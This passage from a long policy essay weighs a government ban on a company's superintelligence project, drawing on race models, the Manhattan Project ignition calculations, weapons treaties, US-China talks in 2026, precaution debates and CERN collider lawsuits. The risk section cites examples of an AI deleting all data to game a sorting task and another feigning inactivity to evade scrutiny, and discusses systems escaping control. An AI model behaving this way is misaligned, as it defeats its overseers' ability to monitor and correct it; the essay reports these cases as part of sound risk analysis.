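In the first row, both countries should race if *C* is below 1.6. Scribner (2026), in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*, describes the race as this kind of "prisoner's dilemma", in which everyone benefits from slowing down but whoever pauses alone falls behind. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each country does best by copying the other, so its choice depends on what it expects the other to do. The worse a government thinks extinction would be, the less confident it needs to be that its rival will pause. At *C* = 2, it should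 pause only if it is at least 79% confident, while at *C* = 5, 20% is enough.

Inspections could supply some of that confidence, but checking compliance is difficult. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that current measurements of its abilities are often wrong. The evidence about intentions is mixed. They find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, draws the opposite conclusion from a plan announced by the chief executive of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. A company's plan is weak evidence of what its government wants, but the government might not stop it.

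### Whether the winner would win anything

The defence argument also assumes that the first country to build superintelligence could control it and use it to dominate the others. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that these assumptions conflict. Superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, and people are most likely to lose control when growth is fast. A government deciding whether to race therefore shouldn't assume both a very large prize and a very small risk. If the risk is above 50%, mutual restraint is better than building alone even for a government that thinks extinction is no worse than subjugation.

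Katzke and Futerman add that a superintelligence under its owners' control could concentrate so much power that it destroyed the liberal democracy it was meant to defend, but the table lists that outcome as a victory.

The military advantage of developing superintelligence first is also uncertain. Some analysts fear that superintelligence could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles or build an impenetrable missile defence, leaving the other side's nuclear weapons useless. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts. If he is right, a nuclear-armed country that came second would still be hard to subjugate. But even a mistaken expectation of losing its deterrent might lead a government to attack its rival first.

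Espionage might also shorten any lead. In 2026 Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). If a rival can copy what the company builds, the project may hasten the danger it is meant to prevent. That is a good reason to demand strong security from the company before accepting that its work protects anyone.

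### The bomb and the atmosphere

Scientists faced a similar choice during the Second World War. In July 1942 Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of physicists in Berkeley to study how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, worried that the heat of the explosion would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction would spread and burn the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon found this very unlikely, but Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, who directed the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago.

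In his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, Compton recalled thinking that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity by burning the atmosphere. He and Oppenheimer agreed that nobody must make atomic bombs unless the calculations firmly ruled this out. Compton rejected the defence argument while his country was at war with one of the worst regimes in history. But American restraint alone would not have removed the danger, because if an atomic bomb could burn the atmosphere, a German one would have done so too.

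But the Germans had the same reason to stop, and a danger that threatens both sides equally can restrain both if both believe in it. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote after the war that the physicist Werner Heisenberg had not given him a final answer on whether a chain reaction might run out of control. He added that Hitler was not pleased by the idea that the earth under his rule might become a glowing star.

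The best-known calculation is *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. They compared the energy fusing nitrogen would release with the energy the heated air would lose as radiation. To be cautious, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei fused far more readily than anyone expected. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, but only by a factor of about 1.6 at the worst point, which was over 100 billion degrees. No bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature. Even if one could, the physicists expected that electrons would lose more energy to light, which would stop the reaction.

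They concluded that expecting the reaction to spread was unreasonable, but called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and its experimental basis was poor. Their report is dated August 1946, more than a year after the Trinity test of 16 July 1945, so the decision to go ahead must have relied on earlier versions of the calculation.

The often-repeated claim that Compton would have stopped the project if the risk exceeded three in a million comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him. She wrote that the calculated chance was slightly lower, so the work continued. No known wartime document supports this, and Compton's memoir describes a demand for a firm conclusion but mentions no numerical limit. In 1976 Bethe denied that the physicists had ever accepted such a probability and insisted that ignition was impossible. The threshold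 is therefore poor evidence of what anyone decided in 1945. If Compton did set it, the 15% in the race model is 50,000 times the highest risk he would have accepted.

The physicists could calculate their risk because they understood the relevant forces fairly well. Nuclear calculations could still be badly wrong. In 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo yielded about 15 megatons instead of the expected six, because the bomb's designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would add almost nothing to the explosion. Nobody has a comparable calculation for superintelligence, let alone one with a known margin of safety.

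The race also turned out to be largely imaginary. In late 1944 an American scientific intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg indicating that Germany was far from building a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined the project out of fear of a German weapon, left once he learned that Germany had no bomb programme. Most of his colleagues stayed, and the test took place two months after Germany surrendered. A government that accepts a risk because of a rival should therefore keep checking whether the rival is really pursuing the technology, and be prepared to stop if it isn't.

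### Protective purposes in weapons treaties

Defence passes the first step of the proportionality test because human rights treaties list national security as a legitimate reason for limiting some rights. The treaties on weapons of mass destruction are more specific about what a government may do for defence.

Governments that join the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 agree "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce or keep biological agents of types and in quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". They may grow anthrax in a laboratory to test a vaccine, but may not stockpile anthrax weapons to deter an enemy that has them. The treaty also bans equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes, with no exception for protection.

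The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 permits a longer list of purposes, including industry, research, medicine, law enforcement, protection against toxic chemicals, and military uses that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity. The types and quantities of chemicals must fit the purpose. Each country may hold no more than one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals in total for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and international inspectors check compliance.

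By analogy, a government could study how to detect, contain and defend against a rival's superintelligence, but could not build its own merely because the rival was building one. Under these treaties, a rival's programme does not justify building the weapons they cover. But a party may withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". A government that thought its survival depended on matching a rival would probably withdraw, so the treaties hold only while their members feel safe enough to stay.

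Purpose exceptions are also easy to abuse. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining the 1972 convention, which has no inspection system. In 2001 *The New York Times* reported that American agencies had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb to learn how it worked. Officials called this defensive, but critics thought it broke the convention's ban on delivery equipment. Outsiders may find it hard to tell defensive research from offensive research.

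An exception for protective purposes would work even less well for superintelligence. A vaccine laboratory can limit itself to a small amount of a pathogen, whereas a single superintelligent system might be enough to cause a catastrophe and could copy itself. A system built for defence could also escape its makers' control as easily as one built for conquest. A useful exception would have to cover defensive work that does not involve building a superintelligence.

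### The survival of a state and the survival of humanity

In 1996 the International Court of Justice considered whether a country may ever use nuclear weapons. The judges split seven to seven on the central question, and the president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, used his casting vote. The court advised that using or threatening to use these weapons would generally be contrary to the law of armed conflict. But it could not "conclude definitively" whether this would be lawful in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake.

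Supporters of the company might argue that if a state may perhaps use nuclear weapons to survive, it may surely take a smaller risk to avoid subjugation. The opinion does not support that conclusion, because it leaves open whether a state may use nuclear weapons even to survive, and it concerns a state that is defending itself. Under the UN Charter, the right of self-defence arises when an armed attack occurs, and a rival's research is not an attack. Any act of self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate.

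The judges also had to consider humanity, because they accepted that nuclear weapons could destroy all civilisation. Bedjaoui wrote in a separate declaration that it would be foolhardy to put a state's survival without hesitation "above the survival of mankind itself". Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen dissented because he thought the court should have declared the weapons unlawful. He observed that ideas of sovereignty had developed before any state could wipe out itself and all the others. On either view, defending one country could hardly justify an act certain to kill everyone, including its own people.

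A *risk* of extinction is a harder case. The government in the race argument hopes that nobody will die, and it thinks holding back would leave the risk in place. The court did not say how small a chance of destroying humanity would be acceptable for the sake of a state, so its opinion does not settle the question. But a government that endangers people in dozens of countries outside its quarrel should bear a heavy burden of proof. It would have to show that its rival was really building the technology and that its own project would reduce the danger.

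The judges also held, unanimously, that states must pursue in good faith and conclude negotiations leading to nuclear disarmament. They relied partly on the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and no treaty creates the same duty for AI. Still, a state that had not seriously tried to negotiate would struggle to argue that a dangerous race was necessary.

### What Washington and Beijing said in 2026

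President Trump considers beating China the main thing in the AI race, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), a statement from the Future of Life Institute, says that in September he also rejected any international scheme to govern AI. His administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so its statements do not refer only to systems that outperform humans.

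China's president, Xi Jinping, has used more cautious language, saying at a White House summit on 24 September that China and the United States had the ability and responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasts this with Trump's remark the same day that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is".

The two governments still agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. The governments also described the deal differently. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) uses "AI" throughout.

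Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who helped negotiate the channel, spoke most openly about both rivalry and restraint. On 10 November he said the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but should have "no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

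Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) that Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's security risks and repeated his call for human control. At the summit, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed careful management. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on press pool reports, reports that he then said the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" that would stifle AI. Turkey's state news agency instead reports that he opposed "globalist" regulation, a position that would leave more room for American rules.

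The next day Bessent announced in an interview that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he also said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He thought China was probably many years behind in making its own advanced chips. If so, the United States more closely resembles the leading country in Roussel and colleagues' model, which is best placed to slow down.

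These exchanges weaken the claim that the two countries cannot cooperate at all, but neither government has offered to stop building more powerful systems. Xi's statements don't prove that China would hold back, and an agreement about military decisions would not help if a system escaped during training. When Trump says he will not allow anyone to stifle AI, Chinese officials have reason to expect the United States to build superintelligence regardless, and by the race argument, they should then build it too.

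## The case against coercion on uncertain evidence

Trump objects to strict AI rules mainly because he thinks they would hold America back against China. Other critics would oppose a ban on the company's project even if no other country were working on superintelligence. Some think a government has no right to restrict people's freedom because of a danger this speculative. Sunstein thinks the strong precautionary principle, which underlies many such bans, cannot guide decisions. Defenders of innovation think societies handle new technology best by correcting harms as they appear.

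### Disputed beliefs and state power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, object on grounds of political legitimacy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a liberal state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Officials must be able to explain a restriction to the people it burdens, especially if the burden is heavy and falls unevenly. For example, a government that restricted open models, which anyone can download and run, would have to persuade the people who benefit from them to give them up because of a speculative danger.

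Rawls, whose conditions for maximin Gardiner borrowed, held the related view that arguments about a country's constitutional essentials should rely on scientific conclusions only where these are uncontroversial. But he did not apply this standard to all ordinary legislation, so it is doubtful whether it would cover a law on how companies may train AI.

A well-founded estimate of the probability of extinction could make belief in the risk less controversial. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody has a sound basis for such an estimate, though they do not object in principle to giving probabilities for unique events.

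People usually estimate probabilities from past frequencies. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. For extinction through AI, forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone can build a superintelligence or whether people would lose control of it.

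A good theory can make up for missing experience. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin harvests worldwide. These calculations work because the system is purely physical. The nearest equivalent for AI is estimating how much computing power a human-level system would need. Those estimates rest on shaky assumptions about the brain and do not address loss of control.

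Forecasters therefore fall back on personal judgment, and their estimates differ by orders of magnitude. A good record on other questions does not show that a forecaster judges rare dangers well, because someone could greatly exaggerate them for a whole career without anyone noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a thought experiment. Two forecasters predict many events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability, and the other does too, except that she never goes below 1%. We would need about 100 million forecasts from each under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the first would score better.

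These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters predict different events, few of which are rare. If someone instead gave a 1% chance to each of 1,000 unrelated events whose true probability was one in a million, she would expect about ten of them to happen, and almost certainly none would. We can therefore test whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks, but passing that test would not show that she could judge the risk from superintelligence.

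Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and forecasting communities overlap with groups that worry about extinction. Under one popular scoring rule, a forecaster who calls an event impossible receives an infinite penalty if it happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to guess high.

They support policies that would help even if the risk of extinction were negligible, but they reject restrictions on AI development. Their argument therefore counts against coercive measures that only the risk of extinction could justify, but not against rules that other dangers justify or against paying for safety research.

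### What the legitimacy principle would rule out

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), published on the legal website Lawfare, the law professor Matthew Tokson replies that the principle, taken seriously, would invalidate a huge number of existing laws and prevent most new ones. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without being able to calculate the risks precisely. Germany's pandemic curfews, for example, relied on predictions that reasonable people disputed. Tokson admits that the uncertainty about AI is greater.

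Tokson seems right about the principle as Narayanan and Kapoor state it. Almost any regulation rests on some belief that a reasonable person could reject. Narayanan and Kapoor could defend a weaker principle that requires stronger justification for more severe restrictions, but it might allow some restrictions on AI development.

Tokson also denies that the estimates come from nowhere. He divides the risk into three steps and finds precedents for each:

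- **Someone builds a superintelligence.** AI already outperforms people at chess, Go and many narrower tasks.
- **Its goals conflict with human interests.** One system trained to sort data quickly found that the quickest way was to delete them all, and another pretended to be inactive to avoid scrutiny.
- **Humanity dies out as a result.** Since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate.

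A forecaster can estimate the probability of each step, assuming the previous ones have happened, and multiply the results, but this compounds the uncertainty about each step. If there are three steps and credible estimates for each run from 10% to 90%, the combined risk could be anywhere from 0.1% to 73%. Tokson's method gives officials reasons they can explain to the public, which matters for legitimacy, but it does not produce a reliable number.

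In a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander pointed out that uncertainty is a problem for opponents of restriction too. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably *increase* the risk of extinction, and they have no reference class for that forecast either. In a footnote, they put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict freedom. That is a moral view, and someone who thinks an AI company is endangering everyone else will put the burden on the company.

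### When intervention becomes extraordinary

By 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor were treating the problem as a matter of degree. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which they wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute, answers the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson thinks AI is unlike earlier technologies because it develops dangerous abilities that even its makers do not foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary measures. Narayanan and Kapoor call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it:

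1. restricts people because of anticipated harm instead of demonstrated harm;
2. burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm;
3. bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration.

The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. They consider voluntary testing before release relatively mild, so this version of their argument counts only against drastic intervention.

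The bill from Sanders and Casar has the first feature but not the third, because Congress would have to pass it. Whether it has the second depends on which danger the ban is meant to prevent. A developer is one step removed from the harm if a terrorist uses its model to design a pathogen, but directly responsible if its own system escapes. The objection is therefore weaker against a ban meant to prevent loss of control than against one meant to prevent misuse.

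Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that governments could stop at a moderate restriction. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took inspections, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although enriched uranium is hard to obtain. They think AI has no equivalent bottleneck because the core techniques are well known and adversaries can catch up within months. A government determined to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to license models and restrict open ones. They ask supporters of such measures where the restrictions would end. MIRI's draft treaty does set exact computing limits, but it would also outlaw some research, the kind of control Narayanan and Kapoor fear.

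Opponents of coercion would rather invest in resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For years, freely downloadable automated tools have found software flaws on a superhuman scale. Attackers could use these tools, but defenders used them too, and software became safer. Governments could similarly help hospitals and power grid operators find weaknesses in their systems, and improve screening of synthetic DNA orders.

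Resilience is a good answer to misuse, but much less convincing against a superintelligence that outperforms the defenders at nearly everything. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence, as usually conceived, an incoherent idea, and they expect people to remain in control of AI far more advanced than today's. They admit they cannot be certain, but warn that drastic measures would make things much worse if they are right. Their disagreement with supporters of a ban over loss of control is therefore largely about what AI could become, and only partly about liberty.

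### A rule that forbids every option

Under a strong precautionary rule, nobody may take a step that could cause serious harm until someone has shown it to be safe. Sunstein argues that a government following this rule could neither regulate, nor do nothing, nor choose anything in between, because every choice creates some risk.

| Option | Harm it might cause |
|---|---|
| Allow the project | The system kills everyone |
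| Ban it | Patients die of diseases it would have cured, or a more reckless country builds it first |
| License it | Inspectors miss a dangerous system, and the checks delay the cures |
| Postpone the decision | The company finishes before the government acts |

The rule excludes every option in the table, so it gives the government no advice at all.

Sunstein thinks strong precaution only seems helpful because people look at some of the risks and overlook others. He blames five habits of thought:

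- **Loss aversion:** people mind losing what they have more than missing an equal gain, so they may neglect cures that never arrive.
- **A belief that nature is benign:** natural diseases then seem less threatening than new machines.
- **Availability:** people worry most about dangers that come easily to mind.
- **Probability neglect:** they concentrate on how terrible an outcome would be and forget to ask how likely it is.
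- **System neglect:** they overlook the side effects of regulation, such as moving the project abroad.

These habits could also make people underestimate the risk of extinction. Nobody remembers a human extinction, so availability could lead people to worry too little about it. Sunstein has argued that people sometimes fail to appreciate truly catastrophic losses. In *Cognitive bias and the precautionary principle* (2010), Steve Clarke also finds a flaw in this part of Sunstein's case and suggests a repair. One difficulty is that officials who compare costs and benefits, as Sunstein recommends, may have the same biases.

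As Steel's consistency requirement showed, a rule that covers only realistic risks of extinction can avoid the paralysis, because missed cures do not trigger such a rule.

Sunstein objects to officials who treat possible harm as sufficient reason to act, without considering the harm their own measure might do. This is not an argument against intervention as such. If it counted against a ban, it would count equally against leaving the company alone. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), he calls the weak version of precaution sensible.

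### The Anti-Catastrophe Principle

Sunstein (2005), in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle — and Managing Fear*, proposes replacing strong precaution with an Anti-Catastrophe Principle. It applies when people face a catastrophic risk and cannot assign a probability to it, in which case regulators might do best to follow maximin.

Sunstein applies this reasoning to AI in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024). The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. Sunstein thinks nobody has a basis for choosing whether the chance that AI causes horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. He therefore largely agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the numbers but does not conclude that governments should reject restrictions.

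Officials can sometimes decide without knowing probabilities. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, they should adopt it. Decisions about AI are harder because its harms could range from nothing to extinction, and its benefits from nothing to trillions of dollars. In such situations, Sunstein asks how much worse the worst outcome is than the other bad ones, and what people would lose by avoiding it.

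In one of his examples, the first option is worth 10 at best and −5 at worst, while the second is worth 15 at best and −6 at worst. Maximin favours the first, but giving up a possible 15 to avoid a −6 would be foolish if the difference between −5 and −6 hardly matters. Maximin is much more attractive if that difference is a matter of life and death.

He concludes that maximin makes most sense under three conditions:

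1. The worst case under one option is much worse than the worst case under the other.
2. Neither option offers hugely greater gains.
3. The safer option does not itself lead to extremely significant losses.

The company's project easily meets the first condition, unless a rival would build the system anyway and a ban would leave the same risk in place. The other two conditions depend on what patients would lose under a ban. Sunstein expects that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in wealth, health and safety. If narrower medical AI could provide most of the cures, a ban would come much closer to meeting his conditions. He adds that a society facing many uncertain catastrophes could spend so much preventing the first few that it had nothing left for smaller but far more likely dangers.

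Even so, he ends by defending precaution. If the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he considers "strong protective measures" reasonable, and he names AI as a possible case. If people end up taking too many precautions, he writes, "so be it". He offers no test for when waiting is imprudent, and says that decision theory cannot supply the judgment the hardest cases require. The company and the government disagree about whether waiting is imprudent. *Cost-Benefit Analysis Versus the Precautionary Principle*, a review essay on Sunstein's book *Laws of Fear*, finds merit in his criticism of precaution but several deficiencies in his alternative.

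### Correcting harms as they appear

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argues in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that governments should allow experiments with new technology unless someone presents a compelling case that an invention will cause serious harm. He thinks courts, consumer protection law and competition can deal with most problems later. He argues that society has to learn from trial and error because nobody can foresee all the uses or dangers of an invention, and that rules based on worst-case scenarios prevent the best outcomes.

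The history of encryption supports the case against coercion. In the 1990s the American government feared that strong encryption would help criminals hide their communications. It restricted exports, proposed a guaranteed way for officials to read private messages, and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping, as Narayanan and Kapoor recount. But society could have recovered from restricting encryption too much or too little, whereas it could not recover from extinction.

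The legal scholar John McGinnis took the dangers of advanced AI more seriously but still opposed a ban. In *Accelerating AI* (2010), he argued that a ban would be futile because other countries would keep developing the technology, and that the government should instead support the development of AI that is friendly to humans.

Similar arguments returned as campaigners pressed for bans in 2026. The writer Michael Lind argues in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (2026) that existing laws, with some modifications, are enough. He thinks supporters of comprehensive regulation wrongly treat AI as a single technology, when it is a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce and national security. He notes that both Trump and Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, have said that existing law already covers dangerous AI. But in the statement he quotes, Khan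 also supports new efforts alongside existing laws. Lind's approach suits medical or financial software better than superintelligence, which by definition would be good at nearly everything. A hospital regulator, for example, would have no reason to inspect an AI company's system before it entered a hospital.

A chartered engineer who writes as "prof serious" makes a more careful case in *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026). He accepts strict rules, including criminal penalties, where engineers have a credible technical basis for expecting a failure. But he worries that rules against speculative harms will entrench mistaken assumptions, protect established companies and obstruct the experiments that would reveal the real risks. He wants governments to build the technical capacity to watch closely, detect harm early and intervene quickly.

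### When nobody can correct the harm

People can correct a harm afterwards only if the harm leaves them able to do so. The Irish Times piece *‘I told you so’ will be too late when it comes to AI* (2026) makes this objection in its title and argues that slowing innovation would be difficult but right.

Liability is also a weak deterrent against disasters much smaller than extinction. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) argues that AI companies underinvest in safety because they face pressure to outpace competitors and are unlikely to pay for all the harm they cause. Suppose an accident killed 10 million people. At $10 million a life, the damages would be $100 trillion, far more than any company could pay. The company's owners can lose no more than the company is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit would not make them careful enough.

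Thierer could answer that his default already has an exception for serious harm. If so, he and the supporters of a ban disagree mainly about what counts as a compelling case. His argument is strong against requiring permission for every new AI product, but it does not show that a government must allow technology that poses a realistic risk of extinction.

Quick intervention also requires preparation, because officials could not halt a dangerous training run unless they already had inspectors, access to the company's laboratories and the legal power to stop it. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid overregulation in the short term while building the capacity to regulate well if the need becomes clear. They warn that if governments start building this capacity only when the risks are unmistakable, the time for "proportionate action" will probably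 have passed. Their approach is compatible with opposing a ban today but not with opposing all intervention, since inspections and reporting duties already restrict a company's freedom.

The case for correcting harms later is strongest if minor AI failures come before a large disaster. Governments could then learn from systems that escape control in small ways and tighten the rules. They would have no such failures to learn from in time if the first system able to escape could also kill everyone.

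## How strong the evidence of danger must be

A government that cannot wait for a disaster has to act on weaker evidence, so it needs a standard for how weak that evidence may be. Judges faced this question between 2008 and 2012, when people in several countries went to court to stop a physics experiment that they thought might destroy the Earth.

### The black hole at CERN

The experiment was the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator in a 27-kilometre ring under the border between Switzerland and France. It belongs to CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, and collides two beams of protons at almost the speed of light. In 2001 two teams of theorists showed that such collisions could produce microscopic black holes if space has extra, hidden dimensions. Critics feared that one of these would settle inside the Earth and pull in matter until it had consumed the planet.

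CERN's reasons for thinking the machine safe changed over time. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, the American law professor Eric Johnson (2017) recounts that physicists promised in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. After the 2001 papers contradicted them, a CERN group relied on Hawking radiation, a process that should make tiny black holes evaporate almost at once. Nobody has observed this process, and in 2004 a pioneer of the theory questioned it. So in 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published an argument meant to hold even if black holes did not evaporate.

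They started from the fact that similar collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, constantly hit the Earth, some with more energy than the collider can produce. KIT, a university in Karlsruhe, estimates in a leaflet that people would have to run about a million LHC experiments to match the natural collisions that the Earth has survived over several billion years.

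This comparison has a gap. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so whatever the collision makes keeps moving very fast and might pass straight through the planet, whereas the collider's beams meet head-on and could make something slow enough to stay. Giddings and Mangano closed the gap by considering white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dead stars dense enough to stop even a fast black hole. If stable black holes could destroy the Earth quickly, cosmic rays would have created some that destroyed these stars long ago, but astronomers can still see old white dwarfs and neutron stars. If black holes grew slowly, they would need longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to do any harm.

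### The court rulings

Most of the lawsuits failed before any judge considered the physics. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner argued that American agencies had to study the collider's environmental impact before it could start. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. By the government's figures, the United States had paid less than a tenth of the construction cost, and it had no vote on CERN's council. The plaintiffs also invoked the European precautionary principle, but the judge held that it was not part of American law.

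In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the Ninth Circuit rejected the appeal because a "speculative fear of future harm" does not give anyone the right to sue. That reason matters more for AI. An American who feared superintelligence could meet the same obstacle, although an AI company in California, unlike CERN, would at least be within the court's reach.

The European Court of Human Rights refused in August 2008 to block the launch of the Large Hadron Collider. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, reports that it gave no reasons in its brief email. Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* notes that the court had yet to decide whether the experiment violated the right to life, so we can learn little from the refusal about what evidence would have been enough.

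Only the German courts explained their standard. A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, wanted Germany to use its CERN membership to limit the collider to energies that older machines had used safely. She thought the Earth might have less than five years left. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to hear her complaint (BVerfG 2010). She tried again in the administrative courts and lost in Münster in 2012, where the judges found no evidence to doubt CERN's safety reports, according to AFP's *German woman fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2012).

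### What the German judges required

A rule in the Karlsruhe decision favours people who fear superintelligence. The greater the potential harm to life, the lower the probability at which the state must protect people. If a scientific project could cause harm of "apocalyptic" proportions, that harm must be practically impossible given current science and technology. If experts seriously discuss such a danger, or cannot fully rule it out, the state must take suitable precautions. If the state itself takes part in the dangerous activity, it must stop.

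The woman still lost, because the BVerfG required her to show first that there was a danger at all. Its conditions for a credible warning were quite specific:

- Isolated warnings are not enough, and neither is a general distrust of physics.
- The person giving the warning must deal with the counterarguments, at an adequate technical level.
- The supporting assumptions must not contradict the established knowledge of the field.
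- Someone must be able to check the feared chain of events independently of the warning itself.

Her case relied partly on ideas such as an "atto-quasar", which she said nobody had published or worked out in theory. Even the few scientists who took the danger seriously claimed only that their models had not been refuted, and most of their colleagues thought the models had been.

She could not make up for this by pointing out that the whole Earth was at stake. The judges held that the size of a feared harm obliges the state to act only once someone has given a coherent warning. Otherwise anyone could stop any research project by describing a terrible enough outcome and demanding that the government disprove it. The judges said the case differed from earlier ones about nuclear power stations, in which everyone agreed that the radioactivity was deadly and argued only about whether engineers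 could contain it.

The size of the potential loss therefore does not make an extinction scenario more credible, but once the scenario is credible, a very small probability is enough to justify restrictions. Separating these two questions seems sensible, and it avoids the problem Taleb and colleagues ran into when they let an infinite loss outweigh everything else.

Under the decision, courts also defer to the government's risk assessment if the government has gathered the available knowledge and assessed the risk responsibly. They do not settle scientific controversies themselves. This deference helps a government that wants to restrict a project as much as one that wants to allow it.

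### How much risk is acceptable

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) thought that his colleagues had never seriously asked how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment may go ahead. He examined the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an older American machine that some people feared could create a "strangelet", a clump of hypothetical matter that might convert all the ordinary matter it touched into more of itself. One group of physicists calculated from the behaviour of stars that the chance of such a catastrophe over ten years was below 1 in 50 million, and called that bound safe.

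Kent multiplied the bound, a risk of at most 1 in 50 million that ten years of running the machine would destroy the Earth, by the world's population, then about 6 billion. This gives an expected 120 deaths. He thinks no government would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people, so the bound alone could not justify this one. The physicists who gave the bound had also written that the machine would be safe to run for 500 million years. If the risk were 1 in 50 million every ten years, the chance of destroying the Earth during that time would be about 63%.

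Kent looked for a better limit in British rules for nuclear waste, under which an annual risk above one in a million of killing about five people is unacceptable. Applying the same standard to everyone alive gives a limit of roughly 10^-15 per year, or one in a million billion. Counting future generations as well would lower it to about 10^-22.

Kent stresses that a bound on the collider's risk is not an estimate of it. The true risk could have been zero, and he accepted that, according to current theory, it was. He also concedes that his limits leave out the benefits of research, which might include discoveries that save many lives. His practical advice, which does not depend on the exact figures, is that society should agree on acceptable limits before anyone builds the machine, and that experts with no stake in the experiment should join the debate.

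### When the safety argument might be wrong

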